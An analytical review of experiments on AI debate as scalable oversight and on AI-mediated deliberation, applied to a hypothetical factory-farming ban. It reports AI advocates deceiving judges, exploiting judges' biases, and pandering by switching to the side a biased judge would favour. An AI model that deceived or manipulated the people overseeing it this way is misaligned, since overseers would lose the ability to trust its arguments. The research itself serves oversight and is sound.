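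Suppose five people disagree about whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each writes a short opinion. One language model drafts a large number of statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the highest-ranked drafts. The participants vote, criticise the winning draft, and receive new versions that take their criticisms into account. The system looks for wording that people will endorse and never argues for or against a lower voting age.

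In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Views within groups also tended to converge after AI mediation, whereas people who only read each other's opinions stayed as divided as before.

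Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that the system's first statements gave minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave them more. They worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements. For a thousand residents, they suggest a hundred tables of ten people. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

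None of this shows that the groups came closer to the right answer. The designers deliberately did not consider whether the opinions were well informed, so if all five people share a false belief about 16-year-old voters, the machine may produce a well-written statement of that belief. The problem is greater for factory farming, because the pigs cannot contribute opinions and five people who enjoy cheap bacon could easily find common ground.

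Some disagreements may have no sensible middle position. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that opposing sides can each have a coherent set of values. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is wrong in itself does not get half of what she wants from larger cages. She might sign a statement in favour of them because they would improve on the present situation, but its readers would not learn what she really thinks or why.

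The participants also never speak to one another. This can make them franker, but they lose the chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of deliberation. A mediator could, for example, use the machine to prepare a first draft, then have the group discuss it face to face.

### Does it matter that the advocate is only playing a part?

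An AI that argues for a ban on factory farming will also argue against one if asked. Research on human groups suggests that this could make its arguments less useful, even if they are good.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people who argue against the group because someone has asked them to. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment, about how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two other members of her group also favoured a low amount. In some groups, another member argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had told him to play devil's advocate. Nemeth had scripted the arguments, which were identical in both versions.

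Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of further support for their original view. The paper's own experiment tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Some groups did not know, some knew that he agreed with the position he had to defend, and some knew that he disagreed with it. People came up with more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one known to believe his assigned position.

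Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But a pretender can still be very persuasive if nobody knows they are pretending. The philosopher Agnes Callard once convinced a class to ban devil's advocacy for the rest of the year by arguing that conversation depends on sincerity. She admits in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate* that she didn't mean any of it and was playing devil's advocate herself.

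These findings probably apply in part to AI advocates. Since the arguments in Nemeth's first experiment were identical, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the speaker. Someone who knows that an AI was told to argue a side might likewise treat its case as an exercise and focus on defending what she already thinks.

On the other hand, the participants were in groups where most people agreed with them. Nemeth says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, but a person alone with an AI faces no majority. That person may also have no sincere opponent available, in which case the AI should be compared with hearing no opposition at all. An AI can also be useful without dissenting. Yan (2025) had 217 university students discuss a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three, and found that a supportive AI teammate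 led groups to make more claims with backing or qualifications than groups without AI did.

The chatbots that Lyu and colleagues built changed people's moral leanings while arguing from an assigned framework, but Nemeth's experiments concern how much listeners think for themselves. If sincerity matters for that, a developer could ask a real rancher to correct the AI's case for ranching and sign it, so that readers know someone believes it. This might help, but it would need testing.

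### Uneven cases and false balance

An AI may write one steelman better than another. Perhaps it learned from many eloquent books against factory farming and only a few good defences of it, or perhaps its later training made it reluctant to defend anything that sounds cruel. The reader would see a strong case for a ban and a weak one against it, and conclude that the ban's opponents have few good arguments.

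A developer can look for uneven treatment of opposing sides by making paired requests, such as for the best case for a ban and the best case against it, and comparing the answers across hundreds of topics. Some differences are easy to spot, as when the AI refuses one of the requests or fills one answer with apologies and caveats. Differences in quality are harder to interpret. If readers find the case for a ban more convincing, the AI may have written it better, or the ban may be the better policy.

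People who hold each view can judge the AI's case for it against the best case they have heard from their own side. If both the ranchers and the campaigners are satisfied, any remaining difference between the cases is more likely to come from the positions themselves. A developer could also have a different model write each case, but the models might differ in persuasive skill.

Making the cases equally good can create what journalists call false balance. A programme does this when it gives a climate scientist and someone who denies climate change five minutes each, as though experts were evenly divided. Suppose one case against a ban claims that pigs feel no pain. Hardly any biologist would agree, but the claim would appear at the same length and in the same confident tone as everything else. A polished, well-referenced essay was once some sign that a position had able defenders, but language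 models can now produce one for any half-sensible view, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute notes in its account of ADEPT.

The best reply to the problem of false balance is to balance only the moral arguments. An AI system can state in its brief that the evidence for pain in pigs is strong, then present each side's arguments about how much that pain should count. This removes the worst cases of false balance, but a weak moral argument that contains no factual mistakes would still get equal treatment.

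An AI could report how many people or philosophers hold each position, but large majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions. It could also give more space to the more plausible positions, but then it would have to decide which ones are plausible, and the reader would again be relying on a single adviser's judgment.

Another reply, based on Mill's third reason, is that working out what is wrong with a bad argument can teach the reader something about her own view. But if she doesn't find the flaw, she may come away believing the argument. Each case could include a page of replies to the others, pointing out their flaws, but she would then have to judge whose arguments were better.

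## Do judges of AI debates reach the right answer when one is known?

To test whether debate leads judges to the truth, experimenters need questions with a ground truth, an answer known independently of the debate, to score the verdict against. Most experiments offer the judge two answers, one of them correct, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time. The judge must also be unable to settle the question alone. Early researchers arranged this by having the advocates read a story that the judge never saw. A set-up in which the advocates can see evidence that the judge cannot is called an information asymmetry.

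### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments, one for the correct answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole text then tried to pick the correct answer, and the arguments did not help them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

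Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and practised debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories. In each turn an advocate could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations for the judge. The judge could question the advocates, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round.

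Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The debates were also about a third shorter. Consultancy failed mainly when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Human consultants who did so fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story in each round as people did, often repeated quotations, and rarely responded to what its opponent had said. In consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its deceptive arguments were easy to spot.

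AI advocates did much better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the newer GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of story. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen versions of its argument, and the researchers kept the one rated most persuasive by a model that had not read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. Letting human judges interrupt a debate with questions did not change their accuracy.

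Khan and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker advocates. As the advocates became more persuasive, an AI judge was right more often in debates and less often in consultancies. In debates, extra skill helped advocates more when they were defending the correct answer. This fits the hope Irving and colleagues expressed in 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But the result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell. The same could happen in a debate about factory farming if an advocate cited an imaginary study of egg prices, much as the personas in Zohny's simulated ethics committee sometimes did. The opponent could say that the study does not exist, but the judge would have only one advocate's word against the other's.

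### When nothing is hidden

When the judge cannot see the story being debated, the debate both gives the judge evidence and tests the arguments. To see whether testing the arguments helps by itself, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included questions in mathematics, programming, logic and science for which the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Three of the nine sets of questions had a hidden text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates, and four models of different strengths, rather than people, played the judge.

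Debate beat consultancy throughout. The comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favourable. Most of the judges gained from debate when there was a hidden text, but on the other written questions the result depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5, weaker than the advocates, improved a little.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, of about the same strength as GPT-3.5, showed no reliable change.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone.
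- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the advocates, also did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could already work out anything its copies' arguments might contain. They also suspect that models have an advantage when they answer alone, because developers train them far more on answering questions than on judging debates.

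Even in the tests where debaters argued about a text hidden from the judges, all the judges did best when they could read the text instead. If the facts about a ban on factory farming fitted into a twenty-page report, a person would probably do better to read the report than to watch two advocates quote from it. Debate about hidden evidence becomes useful when there is too much evidence for the judge to read, or when the judge could not understand it.

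### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues ran debates about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, and in 91% of them the judge began by rating the two answers as almost equally likely. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who might start with false beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and both had sources to cite. The researchers also tested claims about the climate, but only with AI judges.

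Each person answered before hearing from the AI and again afterwards. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both the mainstream group and the sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as largest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points. That figure is the final gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it comes from the harm consultancy did. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

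In consultancies, where a single adviser argued for one answer, about half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive, winning over more than three-quarters of the judges who had started out wrong. But judges could not tell whether their consultant was arguing for the right answer. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges did about as well as people (69.8%), and better (78.5%) with personas that imitated human backgrounds and beliefs.

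### A critic that is free to agree

In all the debates described so far, one advocate had to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops this requirement. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge. For comparison, the same judge also hears the proposer without a critic.

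The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on how well they recognised correct solutions and how well they recognised wrong ones, and averaged the two scores, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. The results, on a scale of 100, were:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change with a critic |
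|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Two things set these pairings apart: the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through the example that was supposed to break the program.

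The judges in the other two pairings also stopped checking, even though their critics were no better than they were. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. The critic is supposed to make the judge more careful, but here it seems to have led the judge to do less of its own reasoning.

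Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show what would happen with an excellent critic and a lazy judge. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

Removing the rebuttals from these debates had almost no effect on the judges' accuracy, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, in which each reply is supposed to narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it. The judges seem to benefit from hearing a good objection but gain little from the argument that follows. More skilled advocates might make better use of the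 later rounds.

### People judging science they don't know

The most recent experiment, from October 2026, combined human judges with strong AI advocates and used no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten subjects in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for early research into such flights and then decided they were not viable.

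Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most a hundred words. The judges were not experts, and each judged only one debate. About half of them started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who talked to a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including group discussions. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people were in this debate condition and about 80 in consultancy.

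The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because the group began well below chance and ten points below the consultancy group. If its members had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. With some 90 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues include people who read a debate as part of the group condition, since accuracy in this larger pool was 61.3%.

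In another condition, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Of these people, 58.4% were right, which is not significantly above chance, so the result does not establish that they had learned something about the subject rather than merely picked a winner.

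The AI judges answered most questions correctly without debate. Among five commercial models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to the other four. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not significant, and consultancy lowered it by about as much. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

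Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. Like Kenton and colleagues, they also see signs that debate works best when the advocates are stronger than the judge, but not by too much. The human judges don't fit this second idea very well, because they knew much less about the subjects than Gemma did, yet they improved while Gemma got worse. Gaps in knowledge and in the ability to follow an argument may need to be treated separately. Judges who know much less than the advocates can learn from them, unless they follow arguments too poorly to tell which advocate is teaching them.

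### Compared with what?

Much of the evidence for debate comes from comparing it with consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues call a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Defenders of this baseline see it as a worst case, showing what might happen if a developer trained an AI to please people who could not tell true answers from false ones.

A fairer comparison lets the consultant choose which answer to defend. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with pictures, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often. The judges did mostly believe it, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, they became much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse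 at accepting right ones. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were less accurate overall with debate than with a consultant that chose its own answer.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how reliable the adviser is. Suppose an adviser answers 95 questions in 100 correctly, and a debate leads the judge to reject one in ten of those correct answers. She loses nine or ten correct verdicts and avoids at most five mistakes. If the adviser were right only 60 times in 100, she would lose six correct verdicts and might avoid as many as 40 mistakes. Debate is therefore best suited to questions on which people have good reason to distrust the AI, which are also the questions on which its reliability is hardest to measure.

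Another comparison separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of hearing them argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge gets a case for each answer but the two consultants do not respond to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 82.2% after a double consultancy and 73.5% after an ordinary consultancy, which presents only one case. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Having both cases to read accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy on easier questions and more than half of it on harder ones. This is encouraging for designs that present the strongest case for each position without a debate, although the advocates here defended factual answers.

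People can also talk to an AI that is trying to help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on hard questions than either the people or the assistant alone. Most people would have an ordinary conversation like this instead of a debate, but none of the experiments with human judges described above compared the two.

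The omission matters more as models improve. On the statements that Carro and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than the people who had read one. Those people would have been right more often if they had asked the model and believed its answers. The argument for debate therefore has to be that people will not always have an AI they can safely believe.

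### How often judges still get it wrong

Human judges made fewer mistakes with debate than with consultancy in every experiment since 2023 except the one with GPT-4 as the advocate. They still made a lot of them:

| Experiment | Questions | Advocates | Wrong after consultancy | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | People | 26% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 | 20% | 22% |
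| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 40% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 42% |

Excluding GPT-4, debate was ahead by about ten points each time. The error rate varied much more, from roughly one verdict in eight to more than two in five. It was lowest when judges were given verified quotations from a single short text that contained the answer. The later experiments had worse results despite using stronger models, presumably because the questions were less clear-cut and many judges started out with mistaken beliefs.

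Some of the mistakes were not the judges' fault. Michael and colleagues estimated that faulty or ambiguous questions would have limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5% accuracy. They also reviewed the roughly 25 debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict and noted everything that went wrong in each. The honest advocate failed to use important evidence in 46% of these debates, and the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38%. The dishonest advocate exploited a mistaken hunch of the judge's in 29%, and the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie, in 25%. Rhetoric or style won the judge over in only 8%.

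Michael and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism, since better advocates would miss less evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of error, and they make a similar point. But dishonest advocates would improve too, and in an analysis like this researchers can only count the tricks they noticed.

Judges would be more useful if they knew when they were likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, they did to some extent. When the researchers set aside every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were correct. Confidence was a poorer guide in the other experiments. The judges that Michael and colleagues studied were wrong in 12% of the debates in which they claimed to be at least 95% sure. Carro and colleagues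 applied the same 75% cut-off as Khan and colleagues, and 26% of the remaining verdicts were wrong. Raising the cut-off to 85% left just over a quarter of the verdicts, and one in four of those was still wrong.

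## What do debate experiments with known answers show about moral questions?

Researchers who work on debate never meant it only for questions with an answer key. Kovařík and Carey give three examples of questions it could help with: how to solve a set of equations, where to have dinner tonight, and which of two immigration policies is better for society. The experiments with human judges have stayed close to the equations. Anyone who treats them as evidence about factory farming has to assume four things:

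1. The moral question has a correct answer.
2. Wrong answers to it are harder to defend.
3. The dispute can come down to something the judge is able to check.
4. The judge can recognise the better case.

Experimenters can choose questions that have a right answer and a text that supports it. Michael and colleagues did this with questions about stories, telling GPT-4 that each question had "a single correct answer" and that it had to quote the story to support its arguments. Nobody can arrange this for the question of whether the suffering of pigs outweighs the benefits of cheap bacon.

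### Facts and values in one question

The question of a ban contains many smaller questions, and the experiments bear on some of them much more than on others:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the known-answer experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The law allows farmers to keep sows in crates | A fact written in a document | Debate should help if advocates must quote the law and software checks the quotations |
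| Pigs in crates are in distress | A fact that experts infer from behaviour and physiology | Debate probably helps a little, as it did when Rahman and colleagues tested claims about COVID-19 |
| A ban would raise the price of pork by a fifth | A forecast | Not much, since the researchers already had the answer to every claim they tested |
| A pig's pain matters as much as a person's | A value | Nothing |
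| The suffering outweighs the benefits of cheap food | Facts and values together | Something about the facts, nothing about how to weigh them |

Debate could therefore improve a moral decision without settling any question of value. Someone who opposes a ban because she thinks pigs barely feel pain has made a factual mistake, and the experiments give some reason to think a debate would correct it. How much this helps depends on how often people disagree about factory farming because they disagree about the facts. Two people could accept the same answer to every factual question in the table and still vote differently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay from OpenAI on testing debate with people, cites research that traces political differences to differences in how people weigh basic moral considerations.

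The essay also warns that facts and values are hard to separate cleanly. "Modern pig farms are cruel" both describes the farms and condemns them. An advocate could prove the description with photographs and then treat the condemnation as proved too.

### What "correct" could mean

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as the Earth went round the Sun when nearly everyone denied it. For a realist, a debate about the ban succeeds if the verdict matches the moral truth. The experiments on factual questions are then at least relevant, because moral questions are also about how things are, but no experimenter can check whether a verdict on a moral question is correct.

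A useful debate experiment needs a false answer that the judge finds plausible, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out. Questions about science can meet this condition because physicists know things that most people don't. Ethics has no comparable group of experts whose answers everyone else would accept, so the moral questions with an agreed answer are mostly ones that nobody needs to debate. A realist might suggest starting with those questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, but the judges already agree on them too and wouldn't find the false answer plausible.

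Other philosophers take as the standard reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and her judgments about particular cases agree after she has adjusted each in light of the other. Suppose our reader believes that it is wrong to hurt animals for pleasure, that her neighbour was wrong to kick his dog, and that it is fine for her to eat bacon. She must revise one of these beliefs or find a difference between the dog and the pig that she is willing to stand by. The OpenAI essay uses the term for a more demanding standard, the answer she would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out her biases.

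Debate suits this standard in one respect, because an advocate gains by finding contradictions in the judge's beliefs, and the judge can confirm a contradiction for herself once she sees it. But she can remove it in more than one way. The ban's supporter will tell her to give up bacon, and its opponent will tell her that she was being sentimental about the dog. Either route might lead her to a stable set of beliefs. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* acknowledges that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, and that they will probably still disagree after reaching it. If so, the same debate could lead a rancher and an animal-rights campaigner to opposite verdicts that are both correct by this standard.

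People who deny that there are moral truths will say that a debate about factory farming has no correct verdict. Some of them think that "factory farming is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. Others think that it tries to state a fact but fails, as every moral claim does. Both groups can still find the debate useful, because it could correct a reader's false beliefs about farms, show her that two of her commitments conflict, and help people who want different things find terms they can all accept.

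Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, so it is harder to define for someone who denies moral truth. They can still object when an advocate exploits errors of fact or logic. But if the advocate wins by making the judge feel sorry for a sow, the objection would have to be that the judge herself, on reflection, would not want to decide that way.

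### Would a wrong moral position be harder to defend?

Irving and colleagues expected lies to lose debates because an invented story is hard to keep consistent. But an advocate for a mistaken moral view may not need to invent anything. It can, for example, accept every fact about pig farms and still maintain that animals' interests count for very little. If the view is consistent, the opponent will find no contradiction to point out.

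An opponent can still challenge a moral claim by drawing out its consequences. If pigs count for little because they can't reason, for example, the same seems to be true of newborn babies. Philosophers often argue this way, and it does make a position harder to defend. But the advocate can reply that babies will grow up, or that humans owe special duties to one another, or can accept the consequence. An advocate who accepts it loses only if the judge finds it unacceptable, whereas one who invents part of a story's plot can be refuted by checking the story.

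It is reasonable to expect the better side to win in a debate when one side's moral position depends on false facts or a double standard, but there is only weak reason to expect this when two coherent sets of values conflict.

### When the judge has nothing to check

Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin. A debate needs to end on something the judge can check, such as a pixel or a line of a story.

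Suppose the advocates in the factory farming debate agree on the number of sows, what the crates do to them, and what a ban would cost, but still disagree about whether sparing one sow is worth an extra £20 on a family's food bill. The judge can't look up the answer to that question, so she has to go by how it seems to her.

Perhaps that is all the check she needs. The advocates could break the question into small cases and rely on her reactions to those, such as whether she would keep a dog in such a crate or pay £20 to let one out. People often argue about ethics this way. It works if her reactions to the small cases are more trustworthy than her view of the whole, and if she knows how to combine them. Irving and colleagues were unsure about the second condition even for ordinary evidence. They thought debate could combine several considerations when the combination is as simple as addition,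 but doubted this would hold in general, particularly when people cannot spell out the criteria they judge by.

An advocate might also argue that the question is too hard to answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this when the advocate can justify it. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. An honest advocate might well say the same about a sow's confinement and a family's food bill. But an advocate can say this about almost any moral question, and debate would be useless if the winning strategy were always to argue that nobody can know. Developers would notice if advocates pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when an advocate should have pleaded ignorance and didn't.

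One simple test, from Irving and colleagues, is to ask the judge for her opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate isn't working. If her opinion has settled, she may have found the answer, but she may also have stopped changing her mind because she was tired.

### An experiment without right answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did not require questions to have known answers. They argue that developers who plan to train AI systems through debate should also test debate on subjective and moral questions. They also point out that an advocate that believes a false claim can defend it without lying, and might do so as well as its opponent defends the truth. So they asked whether AI advocates do worse when they argue against their own views, which an experimenter can test without knowing which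 side is right.

The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model changed its position, which left 145. These include whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have, and whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time.

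Before some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to one model and let it choose which side to defend. They wrote the descriptions to clash with the model's own view. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as vindictive and fond of vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side such a judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

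The advocates expected a vindictive judge, but the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no character to play. The experiment therefore shows that advocates will pander to a judge they expect to be biased, but not whether pandering wins. The result still raises a concern about the original design, in which each advocate chooses its own answer so that neither has to lie. If both advocates know that our reader likes bacon, both might choose to oppose the ban, and she would hear no argument for it.

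The models then debated one another in turns of about 200 words, and each model defended both sides of every question. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A more mundane explanation is that the judge already shared the advocates' views. When the advocates wrote their turns simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. A judge who tossed a coin would have scored about 58%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably agreed with the other models that trainers should not lie about their qualifications. If so, an advocate defending its own view was usually defending the judge's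 view too, and would have had an advantage whether or not sincerity helped. Testing questions on which the judge and the advocates disagreed would distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, at least in people, and so produces more elaborate stories. Another possibility is that the unpopular side needs more explaining. For example, someone can say in one sentence why a trainer shouldn't lie, but needs a longer argument to defend the lie.

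The models therefore wrote higher-rated arguments for the side on which they were less persuasive. Either the ratings were right and the judge often failed to recognise the better case, or the verdicts were right and the ratings reflected polish. AI models produced both the ratings and the verdicts, and without a correct answer nobody can tell which to trust.

Some verdicts clearly depended on things other than the merits. Although every pair of models argued both sides, o3's win rate in the simultaneous debates was 61% against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. When the advocates spoke in sequence, the second speaker won significantly more often than the first in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer what its opponent had just written, and it had the last word.

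### What an AI judge leaves out

Carro and colleagues list the lack of human judges as the first limitation of their study. Developers train language models to give acceptable answers to such questions, so a model may be harder to persuade than a person, or may be persuaded by different things. A model also has nothing to lose if a ban passes, unlike a person who enjoys bacon. Even on factual questions, AI judges are a poor guide to human ones. In the later study by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate but gave weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings.

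The judge in the 2025 experiment was also not far behind the advocates in ability, whereas debate is supposed to help a judge who knows much less than they do. Carro and colleagues say this gap in knowledge is very hard to create for moral reasoning. It isn't obvious what an advocate would need to know about right and wrong that the judge didn't.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people judge AI debates on moral questions. The nearest studies lacked either human judges or a debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three AI models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, but the models assigned the blame themselves. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues had people discuss moral dilemmas with a rule-based or a utilitarian chatbot, with no opposing advocate,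 and then give their views on public policies.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had human judges decide AI debates about detective stories with a known culprit. Slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right. A debate about values gives judges less to check the arguments against, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

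### Measuring success without an answer key

If nobody can check whether a moral verdict is correct, researchers need some other sign that a debate has gone well. Several exist, but each could also appear when a judge has been manipulated. For example, an advocate could convert every judge to the doctrine that only creatures able to make agreements have any moral claim on us, partly by steering them away from the best objections, such as that the doctrine gives babies no moral claim.

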